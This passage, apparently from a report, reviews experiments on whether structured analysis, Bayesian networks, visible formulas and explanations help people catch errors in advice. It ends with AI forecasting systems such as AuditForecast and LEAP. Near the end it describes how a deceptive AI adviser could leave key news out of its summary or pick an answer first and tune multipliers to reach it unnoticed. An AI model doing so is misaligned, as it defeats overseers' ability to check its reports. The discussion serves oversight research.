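The same 50 analysts then estimated the probability of each tribe in a questionnaire. These results appeared separately but count as part of the same trial. The four probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but on average they added up to 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it. The average error for each tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests that ACH helped.

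ACH did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were most informative. The average correlation between their ratings and the correct values was 0.68, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Yet within the ACH group, those who judged this well were hardly any more accurate about the tribes, because they had no good way of combining the useful evidence they had identified.

The researchers achieved more by correcting the answers afterwards. They first recalibrated each analyst's probabilities, replacing them with the nearest set that adds up to 100 percent. For example, answers of 30, 40, 60 and 50 percent add up to 180, so subtracting 20 from each gives 10, 20, 40 and 30. This reduced the average error across all analysts from 23 points to 15 and almost eliminated the difference between the groups. Averaging the recalibrated answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to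 9 points, and averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of that benefit.

The analysts' accuracy was low to begin with, however. Writing 25 percent for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, slightly lower than the typical analyst's error after recalibration. Averaging random numbers reduced their error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers did. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts' answers contained some information.

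Software can make both corrections without understanding the argument. Unlike an ACH matrix, a probability model that covers all the hypotheses has the first correction built in, because its probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

### Vaguer evidence, and a different layout

Defenders of ACH could object that real intelligence doesn't arrive as exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore used vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. A background check might describe a suspect as "likely" to be a gang member, and informants were graded with the letter and number codes that agencies use for reliability. Participants first stated what probability each phrase or code meant to them.

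These cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with the numbers that person had given. People who used ACH did no better on several of these tests. They also treated some evidence as favouring one side when it favoured neither.

Karvetski and Mandel describe an earlier experiment in which participants using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency. The researchers suspect that people copied a repeated pattern from one row to the next. For the pump, listing the vibration warning and the wear report one above the other in a matrix may therefore encourage an overseer to double-count them rather than help the overseer notice the overlap.

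The evidence on confirmation bias, the problem ACH was meant to solve, is no more encouraging. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which ACH did not reduce it. Participants applied the version taught to British analysts to a scenario adapted from the Iraqi weapons intelligence. The experiment was small and had a less than even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In a larger experiment with 191 law students, both those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

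The matrix's layout may be part of the problem. Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, a secondary summary of the research, describes a 2024 experiment in which listing the hypotheses as rows instead of columns reduced confirmation bias. The 161 participants, from a British university, saw the same evidence in the usual matrix, the rearranged matrix, or paragraphs of text. Those who could read all the evidence about one hypothesis along a row were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence. This change would be easy to make in an AI adviser's output, though the finding needs to be replicated.

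The same research included 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, most of whom didn't have the bias. Two-thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on conflicting evidence. The researchers then changed how credible some of the evidence was, which should have changed the answer. Among those who weighed both sides, 98 percent responded correctly, compared with 73 percent of those who looked only for support and 33 percent of those who looked only for conflict. The last group had just nine people, but its result raises doubts about ACH, which teaches all analysts to rely only on conflicting evidence.

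Product on Purpose also reports a 2025 experiment by Otzipka in which people using ACH became more confident in their judgments of guilt without becoming more accurate or less biased. If that result holds up, ACH has the effect that sceptics fear from an AI adviser's calculation, though here people were reassured by a table they had filled in themselves.

Six experiments on ACH, described in seven articles published by 2023, together show little or no overall benefit to judgment. The experiments are not entirely independent, since David Mandel is an author of both trials detailed above, but other researchers ran the studies of confirmation bias and got similar results.

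A looser structure may work better. An online experiment compared unaided reasoning, a technique with steps in a fixed order, and TRACE, a tool that supports analysts without imposing a sequence. TRACE produced the highest-quality reasoning, though a well-reasoned report can still be inaccurate.

### Groups that built probability models

TRACE came out of a US research programme that also funded BARD, software for building Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a probability model drawn as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each factor. Other researchers have put such networks between an AI system and its decisions. The BARD experiments tested whether people reason better when they build the networks themselves, so they are the closest human analogue to requiring a probability model from an AI adviser.

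Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, illustrate the idea with a delayed journey. Traffic has a 40 percent chance of occurring and, on its own, causes a delay 90 percent of the time. Rain has an 80 percent chance and, on its own, causes a delay 60 percent of the time. Nothing else causes delays. If the two causes act independently, the chance of a delay is:

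1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.67

The network also works backwards, from effects to causes. A traveller who arrives late should raise the probability of rain from 80 to 89 percent. If the traveller then learns that traffic was heavy, they should lower it to 81 percent, because the traffic already accounts for most of the delay. People find this second adjustment difficult, but the software makes it automatically.

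Cruz and colleagues gave 59 people three long reasoning problems. One group used a version of BARD for individuals, and the other wrote answers in a blank document after general training in reasoning with probabilities. The BARD group earned 48 percent of the available marks and the other group 32 percent. The gap was wider on the questions the problems explicitly asked, where the BARD group earned 48 percent and the other group 20 percent. Some of the difference may come from training, since the BARD group received three and a half hours of it and the other group an hour and a half.

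In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) tested the full BARD system, in which team members first work alone and then see and discuss one another's anonymous work. They randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams and 58 people to work alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks, the teams earned 41 percent of the marks and the individuals 17 percent. The difference was very large on each of the three problems. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that funded the work, had planned its own independent test, but so many volunteers dropped out that it produced no usable results. About half the participants in Korb's trial also dropped out, although they were paid.

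Because the trial compared teams with individuals, it is hard to know how much the Bayesian networks contributed. The experiment by Cruz and colleagues suggests that the networks contribute something, since its participants all worked alone. BARD's developers also ran the trial and chose problems that suited Bayesian networks. But they taught the individuals pen-and-paper methods that few working analysts would know and that could solve every problem exactly.

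A more serious limitation for anyone overseeing an AI adviser is that the problems included all the probabilities. Participants had to work out how the factors were related, and the software did the arithmetic, so the trial covered errors in structure and calculation but not in inputs. In the pump example, this would be like getting correct failure rates and sensor statistics from someone who had already checked the maintenance records.

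Even structural errors persisted. The last part of one problem involved dependent evidence, like the pump's shared sensor. A network represents this dependence correctly only if the person building it draws the arrow. BARD teams averaged 5.4 marks out of 16 on that part, and individuals averaged 3.0. Participants lost some marks by leaving reasons out of their reports, so the scores overstate how often they misunderstood the problem.

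The participants also built their own models, whereas an overseer would receive a finished one. Korb and colleagues describe another experiment that is closer to what an overseer does. People chose the variables and arrows for a problem, then rated several structures that supposedly came from other members of their group and revised their own. Both the revised structures and the ones they rated highest were substantially better than their first attempts. Most people could apparently recognize a better structure when they had several to compare. An overseer who sees only one calculation from an AI adviser has nothing to compare it with, so asking for two or three alternative structures might be an easy improvement.

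### What the audit trail is worth

Many defenders of structured techniques would say these trials measure the wrong thing. Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that the quality of the analysis is a better test than accuracy, since even a good probability estimate can look wrong afterwards. He expected a shared matrix to show colleagues exactly where they disagreed and to make the argument less personal. On this view, a technique can be worth requiring even if it doesn't improve the first answer, as long as it helps a supervisor or an inquiry find out what went wrong.

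Direct evidence for this is thin. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, reviewed a small sample of 63 intelligence reports for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Only 18 mentioned using a structured technique. Those 18 covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others, although analysts may be more likely to use the techniques on broad questions. In some of them, the key assumptions and the logic behind the technique were not transparent, even though the techniques are meant to leave an audit trail. The review also found that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether the techniques improved their work.

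A reader of an ACH matrix also needs to know which rules its author followed. Dhami and colleagues point out that British Defence Intelligence's manual departs from Heuer's method. It tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so evidence in favour of a hypothesis counts. Two ACH matrices can therefore rank the same hypotheses differently.

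The best support for the defenders comes from the tribe experiment, though it wasn't designed to test their claim. Every analyst in the ACH group left a matrix, so the researchers could compare all 25 conclusions with the working behind them, but they could do this for only 16 of 25 in the other group. The researchers had a detailed coding scheme and the correct answer, and a busy supervisor would have neither. But checking whether a conclusion matches its own matrix requires no knowledge of the tribes, and that check alone would have flagged nine of the 25 ACH analysts. A supervisor who saw only the conclusions would have had no reason to question those nine more than the rest.

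## A visible pricing formula: the apartment experiments

Analysts in the ACH trials filled in their own tables, but an overseer usually receives a finished calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what people do with one. Across four randomized experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a formula. Some could see how the formula worked, while others saw only the price it gave. Although the formula produces a price rather than a probability, it resembles a probability model in having a list of factors, a number for each, and a rule for combining them.

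### Estimating prices with a formula

The researchers built the formula from apartment sales on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. The simpler version used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A longer version added six more factors, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Each version explained 82 percent of the variation in prices.

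The original experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people, recruited online, to five groups of about 250. Four groups got the two-feature or the eight-feature version of the formula, with its workings either visible or hidden. The fifth got no formula. Everyone could see all eight features of every apartment. With one exception, the four groups with a formula saw the same formula price for each apartment, rounded to the nearest $100,000.

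Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the formula's price, saw that price, and gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. The gap between their guess and the formula's price measured how well they could predict the formula, and the gap between their own estimate and the formula's price measured how closely they followed it. Ten of the new apartments were ordinary, but the last two had one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The formula priced those two far too high, so anyone who followed it closely on them had failed to correct its error.

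People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the other groups at predicting its output, but on the ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature version. They reported slightly more confidence in it, though that difference was not significant in a repeat of the experiment. People with a formula estimated prices more accurately than people without one, and on average they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the formula's price.

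On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. The group with no formula gave lower estimates than both of these groups. Visibility had a small effect, accounting for just under 1 percent of the variation in how far participants departed from the formula's price. The repeat used 750 new participants and cut prices to a tenth of the originals to resemble typical US prices. Visibility accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in that experiment.

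The result for the two-bathroom apartment was less clear. In both experiments, people who saw the formula ended up further from the actual sale price than people who didn't, but the difference in how closely the two groups followed the formula could have been due to chance. These findings are hard to reconcile, because moving away from an inflated price normally means moving towards the true one.

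### A second bathroom for $350,000

The formula's failure is easiest to see next to an ordinary apartment from the practice round:

| Apartment | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Two-feature formula | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice apartment | 1 | 1 | 750 | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| Two-bathroom test | 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| Three-bathroom test | 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | None (invented) |
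| Small three-bathroom test, used in a later experiment | 1 | 3 | 350 | $1,140,000 | None (invented) |

Someone who checks the price of $1,516,000 will find that the arithmetic is correct and that the apartment has three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The figure of $350,000 for a bathroom also doesn't sound absurd in Manhattan.

The trouble is what the $350,000 stands for. Among the 20 ordinary apartments that participants saw, every one-bedroom apartment had a single bathroom, and every apartment with two bathrooms had at least two bedrooms. In sales like these, an extra bathroom is a sign of a larger and grander home, and the formula credits the bathroom with part of that difference. The figure works as long as bathrooms and bedrooms increase together. It doesn't give the value of squeezing another bathroom into a one-bedroom apartment, where it would take up living space. The first two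 apartments in the table are the same size, and the formula adds $350,000 for the second bathroom, but the apartment that had one sold for $200,000 less. (The two may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't mean that the second bathroom lowered the price.)

This is a structural error, because the value of a bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms and the formula treats it as fixed. It is not an omission error, even though the two-feature version leaves out bedrooms, because the eight-feature version includes them and still prices the three-bathroom apartment at about $1,476,000. That version adds one amount for bedrooms and another for bathrooms, so it can't adjust the price for an unusual combination of the two.

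A probability model can fail in the same way. Suppose the likelihood ratio of 3 for the pump's vibration warning was estimated from pumps running at normal speed, but today's pump is running at double speed, when most healthy pumps vibrate too. The ratio is still correct for the original pumps, and nothing on the page shows that this pump is different. To catch the error, the overseer would need to know which cases each number came from. An AI adviser could be required to state this.

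### Overload, or a convincing reason?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, meaning that people busy with the formula's numbers may not notice that an apartment has one bedroom and three bathrooms. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who saw the formula correctly guessed that it would give a very high price, and that guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who couldn't see the formula guessed a lower price, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout.

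In the next experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the formula, and revised their estimates afterwards. Those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting it. This result fits both overload and anchoring, because they had already looked at each apartment without distraction and the number on their screen was now their own first estimate. The researchers also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the formula's price, as a share of the distance between the two. That share did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature version and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not change significantly when the researchers attributed the same prices to a human expert.

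The last experiment, with 800 people, removed the anchor by no longer asking them to guess the formula's output. It used the two-feature version and two invented apartments with three bathrooms. Half the participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected it less than people who didn't. With the message, people corrected it more, and the remaining difference between visible and hidden formulas could have been due to chance.

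Anchoring on the earlier guess therefore can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits better, but a formula with three numbers isn't much to take in. If overload were the main cause, the eight-feature version should have made people miss more errors, and the researchers saw no strong effect of that kind. (The visible eight-feature version did lead to the worst estimates on ordinary apartments.)

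Another possibility is that the formula persuades people by giving them a reason for its price. Someone who wonders why a small apartment should cost $1.5 million can see that the bathrooms contribute $1,050,000. A pilot study offers some support. After participants had seen the two-feature formula applied to a few apartments, their first estimates for new ones, made before they saw its prices, were closer to those prices than other participants' estimates were. The researchers think they had learned the figures of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. People who have adopted a rule have trouble noticing where it fails. The red message would help with this problem as well as with overload, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

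The researchers also knew which apartments were unusual and named the features responsible in the message, which left participants with much less to work out themselves. They suggest that a separate program could learn to flag such cases, but this would be harder and would presumably produce some false alarms. With an AI adviser, the program would have to be outside the AI's control, because otherwise the AI could leave a case unflagged.

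### Bike rentals and a transparent predictor

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to favour showing people how a model reaches its predictions. They asked 280 people to predict hourly rentals in a bike-sharing scheme from the weather and the time. Participants could use a statistical model whose predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average. The model adds up separate contributions from factors such as temperature and wind speed, and half the participants saw a graph of each contribution.

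People who saw the graphs were off by 108.8 bikes on average, compared with 115.9 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), although it was in the same direction in all three versions of the task. Confirming an effect this small would take well over 1,000 participants. Control over the predictions made a larger difference. People who had to accept or refuse the predictor's answers wholesale were off by 128.3 bikes on average, compared with 100.0 for people who could change them freely.

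Even a confirmed gain wouldn't show that the graphs help people catch errors. The predictor was more accurate than most participants, so anything that made them follow it more closely would have improved their accuracy. The study included no deliberately unusual cases, and participants who refused the predictor never saw its answers.

The same researchers later gave people a seriously flawed predictor of bike rentals in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026; XAI is short for explainable AI). They had trained it on too little data, so it made mistakes such as predicting more rentals in high winds. The 42 participants saw its graphs and practised on 16 cases, learning the true answer each time. The predictor got half of these cases badly wrong. On new cases, participants were off by 99.3 bikes and the predictor by 120.6. But when asked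 where the predictor was most wrong, participants picked the right range only about a third of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. They may have made better predictions by relying on common sense about cycling or on what they had learned from the feedback. Since everyone saw the graphs, the study can't show whether the graphs helped.

### Used cars and advice in parts

In the used-car experiment from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The experiment measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Written explanations made participants more likely to follow correct advice but no better at overriding wrong advice.

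The experiment also split the advice into components for half the participants. They saw the AI's overall verdict, one verdict based on the car's photographs, and another based on its specifications. The other half saw only the overall verdict.

| | Overall verdict only | Components shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| *When the components agreed:* | | |
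| Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| *When the components disagreed:* | | |
| Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its components agreed, but participants treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right. The components' verdicts also came from the same AI, so the second added little independent evidence. However, the fall from 37.5 to 25.0 percent is based on only eight cars.

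The AI reached its overall verdict in a separate run, in which it saw the photographs and specifications together. The verdict was therefore not calculated from the displayed components that seemed to support it, and participants had no way to discover this.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from mixing good advice with bad. When the advice is mostly good, showing more of the workings has had anywhere from no clear effect to a modest benefit. When the advice is wrong, none of these experiments shows that visible workings help people reject it, and in two of them people did worse when they saw the workings. Average accuracy hides this difference, as in the earlier pump example. In a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, explanations improved performance only slightly over AI advice alone,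 and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

The kind of flaw probably matters too. A graph showing more cyclists in strong winds looks wrong to anyone who has ridden a bike, whereas $350,000 per bathroom looks reasonable until someone applies it to an unusual apartment. Practice could widen this difference. People using the flawed bike predictor saw it fail eight times before their predictions counted, but people pricing apartments practised only on ordinary ones, so they had no chance to learn that the price per bathroom could produce bad estimates.

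Timing may explain some of the rest. Bohlen and colleagues showed their graphs once, before the task, so the graphs couldn't draw attention away from individual cases. The apartment formula appeared next to every apartment, and it did no harm when people had made their own estimates first. An overseer could likewise write down a rough probability before opening the AI adviser's calculation.

People's expectations also affect how they react to seeing a system's workings. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 41 people wrote about an emotional experience while software scored how positive the text was. Some saw only the overall score, and others also saw each word coloured according to its contribution. When the score clashed with the writers' own view, those who saw the colours rated the software as more accurate than the others did, and when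 it matched, they rated it as less accurate. The study measured opinions, not decisions, but the first result is worrying for oversight, because a surprising answer is a good reason to check the calculation, and the display made such answers easier to accept.

The content of a display may matter as much as its presence. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a crowdsourced experiment that combined two explanations of an AI's prediction. One was an ordinary breakdown of how each feature contributed to the prediction, and the other highlighted information that people had missed in their own judgments. Seeing both improved on unaided decisions by more than seeing the breakdown alone or no explanation. The red message in the apartment experiment similarly directed people to a fact about the apartment that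 they might have overlooked.

The visible formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the unusual apartments, because they could easily see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a hidden formula. They were studying the formula to find a case where it would fail, while their participants were pricing one apartment after another. An AI adviser's probability model may likewise be more useful to specialists who test it on difficult cases in advance than to an operator who receives it with each recommendation.

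## AI forecasts written as probability calculations

Participants in the apartment experiments all used a formula that researchers had fitted in advance, but an AI adviser facing a new question has to write its probability model on the spot. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called AuditForecast. It consists of instructions and a fixed report format for an AI system that can search the web and run code. Other AI forecasters typically gather evidence, discuss it in prose and then give a number, so a reader can't tell how the evidence led to it. AuditForecast requires a starting probability, a list of adjustments and a multiplication.

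### Three stages and one share price

In the first stage, the AI system looks for a quantitative model that fits the question, such as a formula for how far share prices usually move in a day. It then searches for the numbers the model needs and calculates a base probability, p₀. If no model fits, it estimates p₀ by judgment.

In the second stage, the AI system looks for factors that the base probability, p₀, leaves out. For each one, it has to cite evidence and explain why p₀ doesn't already cover it, which Cao and colleagues call a scope check. It then runs an independence check, merging or dropping factors that share a cause.

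In the third stage, the AI system gives each factor a multiplier, which stands in for a likelihood ratio (LR), and code combines them:

final odds = p₀/(1 − p₀) × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The code then converts the odds back to a probability. This is the pump calculation with a more carefully constructed prior.

One of the paper's examples asks whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The overnight price was $296.71. The AI system assumed that the price was as likely to drift up as down and that a typical daily move was 1.53 percent. Reaching $300 required a rise of 1.1 percent, or 0.72 typical moves, and the normal curve gives a 23.6 percent chance of a rise at least that large. Three factors then adjusted the figure:

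| Step | Multiplier | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | | 0.308 | 23.6% |
| Stock index futures fell overnight | 0.85 | 0.262 | 20.8% |
| Shares had often passed $300 during the day but closed above it only once | 0.78 | 0.204 | 17.0% |
| Strong earnings and a share buyback | 1.12 | 0.229 | 18.6% |

Three AI research systems that wrote prose reports put the chance of Apple's stock closing above $300 at 75, 45 and 43 percent. It closed below $300, but one outcome isn't enough to tell which forecast was most sound.

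A reader who knows a little about markets can see that this calculation probably counts the same market news twice. The overnight price was already 0.4 percent below the previous day's close of $297.84, and the main index futures were down 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Apple's overnight fall probably reflected the same news as the fall in futures, so the first factor counts that news again, much as the pump's warning and wear report counted one sensor twice. The report justifies the factor on the grounds that the base probability assumes no drift, but the starting price had already fallen.

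Removing the factor raises the forecast only to 21 percent. The starting price matters more. If the AI system had started from the previous close, the futures factor would have belonged in the calculation, and the forecast would have been 26 percent. A reader can work this out from the calculation in a few minutes, but couldn't from any of the prose reports.

### A formula that doesn't give its own answer

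Another example is a forecast of whether the Seattle Mariners would beat the St. Louis Cardinals at baseball. The report prints a formula that compares the teams' records, 11 wins and 15 losses against 14 and 10, and gives the result as 0.47, but the formula gives 0.34.

The report mentions pulling both records towards an even split because the season had only just begun, but it doesn't show this step. Getting from 0.34 to 0.47 takes an adjustment equivalent to adding about 54 wins and 54 losses to each team's record, so the unstated assumption has about four times as much weight as the games the teams had played. It also changes which team the forecast favours. With the report's two multipliers, for the venue and the starting pitchers, the Mariners have a 56 percent chance of winning if the base is 0.47 and a 43 percent chance if it is 0.34.

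The Mariners won, and a large adjustment early in the season may well be sensible, but the report omits the number that mattered most. A third example, about a singer's weekly streams, has a similar gap. Its stated assumptions put the total between about 216 and 231 million, above the 206 million threshold, yet the base probability is 72 percent. The difference comes from a "moderate variance" that the report doesn't quantify.

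AuditForecast does the final multiplication in code, so errors there are unlikely. The base probability can come from any method the AI system chooses, and a short description of the method may not be enough to reproduce that probability. Ordinary software could catch the Mariners discrepancy by rerunning the printed formula. An overseer could also insist on seeing the code.

### How much accuracy improves

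Cao and colleagues tested AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 on 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026, each within a week of the forecast. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The comparison system used the same AI and searched the web but reached its probabilities in prose:

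| Source of questions | Number | Prose-style forecasts | AuditForecast | Market prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, a prediction market | 562 | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| Kalshi, a prediction market | 220 | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| FutureX, a forecasting benchmark | 49 | 0.1274 | 0.0922 | |

The error fell by 9 percent on Polymarket and 15 percent on Kalshi. Two other AI systems also improved overall on all three sets, although neither beat the market prices on Kalshi. Many of the questions concern share prices on the same days, and share prices tend to move together, so the 831 questions provide less evidence than 831 independent questions would.

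The gains were largest on questions suited to quantitative modeling. GPT-5.4's score improved from 0.1599 to 0.1257 on Polymarket's cryptocurrency questions, but only from 0.2538 to 0.2517 on its sports questions. Both sports scores are slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time.

Most of the forecasts' accuracy seems to come from the base probability. On 369 Polymarket questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980 (lower is better), and the extra factors improved this to 0.0938. Two specialised time-series programs, which received a year of past data for each question, scored about 0.124.

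The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, on 37 Polymarket events, to see which ones mattered. The full method scored 0.0764. It scored 0.0817 without the scope check, 0.0824 without the independence check, and 0.0815 when the AI system weighed the factors in prose instead of multiplying. Every change made the forecasts worse, but the differences are tiny for such a small sample. If two versions give one event probabilities of 20 and 30 percent, the outcome of that event alone can shift the gap between their scores by 0.005, about as much as each change did.

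A larger comparison, on 149 questions, is more useful for drafting a rule for AI advisers. The researchers told the AI system to list its evidence, give each item a weight and combine the weights by any method. It nearly always started at 50 percent and added or subtracted from there. With GPT-5.4, these forecasts scored 0.1241 on Polymarket and 0.1596 on Kalshi, compared with 0.1151 and 0.1462 for AuditForecast. They would satisfy a rule that only required an AI adviser to show its calculation, because they show every step. But nothing in them justifies starting at 50 percent, so the rule would also need to require a reason for the starting probability.

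### What the record revealed afterwards

Because the reports list each factor separately, the researchers could look for patterns in the mistakes. They gave an AI judge a set of GPT-5.4's share-price forecasts and their outcomes. The judge searched the web for what had happened between each forecast and its outcome, then assessed every factor.

It found that 73 percent of the factors pushed the forecast in the right direction and that 66 percent of the multipliers were about the right size. Multipliers were too strong much more often than too weak. The forecasts included 74 percent of the important factors that were knowable at the time.

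News of a ceasefire with Iran had driven a broad market rally, but only about half of the share forecasts resolving on April 22, 2026 counted it as a factor. The AI system had often found the news and mentioned it in its summary of the search results.

A reader had two ways to notice an omission here before the outcome, though omissions are usually the hardest errors to see. AuditForecast's report format includes the search summary as well as the factors, so a reader could look for news that appears in the summary but not among the factors. A reader with the whole day's forecasts could also ask why the ceasefire mattered for one company and not for another. Neither check requires much financial knowledge, but nobody has tested whether people would make them.

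The audit was done with hindsight. A ceasefire looks decisive once the market has risen, and the judge was told to mark a factor correct if it pointed toward what later happened. As with the pump, a single outcome is a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound, so some factors may have been marked wrong despite being reasonable, or marked correct through luck. The audit doesn't show that a person could have caught the errors when the forecasts were made.

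It also doesn't test a deceptive AI adviser. The same AI system writes the search summary, chooses the factors, checks them for overlap and sets the multipliers. A deceptive system could leave the ceasefire out of both the summary and the factors. It could also pick an answer first and then choose multipliers that produce it. Starting from Apple's base probability of 24 percent, three multipliers of 1.3 give 40 percent, and three of 0.77 give 12 percent. Neither multiplier would look unusual beside the 0.78 in the real report.

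Repeating a forecast gives an overseer some protection against careless numbers, though a dishonest adviser could still be consistent. Across five runs on 50 questions, GPT-5.4's forecasts had an average standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. When the same factor came up in several runs, its direction was consistent in 86 percent of cases. In the rest, the direction changed between runs, and an overseer could find those cases without any expertise.

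The independence check also reduces double-counting but does not eliminate it. Two stronger AI systems acting as judges each found a double-counting rate of 12.7 percent without the check. With it, one found 5.8 percent and the other 8.7 percent.

### Rating one piece of evidence at a time

*LEAP* makes it harder for an AI system to choose numbers that add up to a preferred answer. The system sees the question and a single piece of evidence, but not the other evidence or the running total, and reports what that piece implies (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). A fixed table turns many of its verbal judgments into numbers. For example, strong support for an answer can mean that the evidence is 85 percent likely if the answer is true and 15 percent likely if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. A fixed calculation then combines the numbers with a prior. Because the system sees the question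 each time, it could still tilt every rating toward a preferred answer, but it couldn't fine-tune the total.

Rerunning the calculation without one item also shows the reader how much that item mattered. In a forecast of the highest price of Apple's shares on January 23, 2026, the prior and two of the 17 pieces of evidence carried over 99 percent of the weight, so a reader could safely ignore the other 15. LEAP had automatically rejected another item, an analyst's price target of $190 that the AI system had misread as an estimate of the next day's high.

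The same example also appears to count the previous day's high, $250.74, twice. It was one of the two influential pieces of evidence, but the prior was already based on the last seven daily highs and centred on the same figure. LEAP groups pieces of evidence that share a source, but this repetition was between the evidence and the prior. Removing the repeated item would widen the forecast's standard deviation from $5.70 to about $6.40, so the published forecast was somewhat too confident. Its central estimate of $250.16 was also slightly less accurate than the $249.00 that the AI system gave when it read all the evidence together. The true figure was $249.41.

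Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 347 tasks, using the same evidence for both. Of these tasks, 157 were forecasts, and most of the rest were questions about hard-to-find facts. LEAP gave more accurate answers with all five AI systems tested, but its Brier scores were better with only three.

In a closer analysis of 60 tasks using GPT-5.4-mini, the ordinary approach of reading everything together scored 0.269 and LEAP scored 0.206, where lower is better. Giving the ordinary approach the same prior and a similar computing budget improved its score only to 0.250, so the separate ratings and fixed calculation seem to account for some of LEAP's advantage. But LEAP, like AuditForecast, depends heavily on its starting point, and without its prior it scored 0.281, worse than the ordinary approach.

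### Choosing the factors before seeing the case

An AI adviser could also mislead by selecting factors that suit the case at hand. BIRD, which Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, introduced, limits this by having the AI system list the factors before it sees the details. For a decision about where to put charging stations for electric cars, it first lists what matters for any site, such as accessibility. It then rates combinations of these factors on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The software uses those ratings to estimate a probability for each factor and combines them with a fixed formula:

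probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)]

If two factors each make a site 75 percent likely to be suitable, the result is 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625), or 90 percent. In odds, this is 3 × 3 = 9, or 9 to 1. The formula assumes that the factors are independent and that the odds start out even, so it leaves out the base rate. That may be acceptable for comparing two sites but would be a serious fault in a forecast of something rare.

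*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the even starting odds but tries to fix the independence assumption. The AI system generates many more factors and groups those that reflect a common underlying cause. ANCHOR then averages the answer from the simple formula with one from a network that includes the common causes. The AI system builds this network itself, whereas an institution specifies the networks in the next section.

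The researchers tested ANCHOR on pairs of situations in which human judges had decided whether one supported a conclusion more strongly than the other. They measured agreement with the judges using an F1 score, on which 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.33. With the same AI system, ANCHOR scored 0.61, BIRD scored 0.53, and asking directly for a probability scored 0.47. ANCHOR's probabilities therefore matched human intuitions better, but the judges never saw a calculation, so the result doesn't show that people can check those probabilities.

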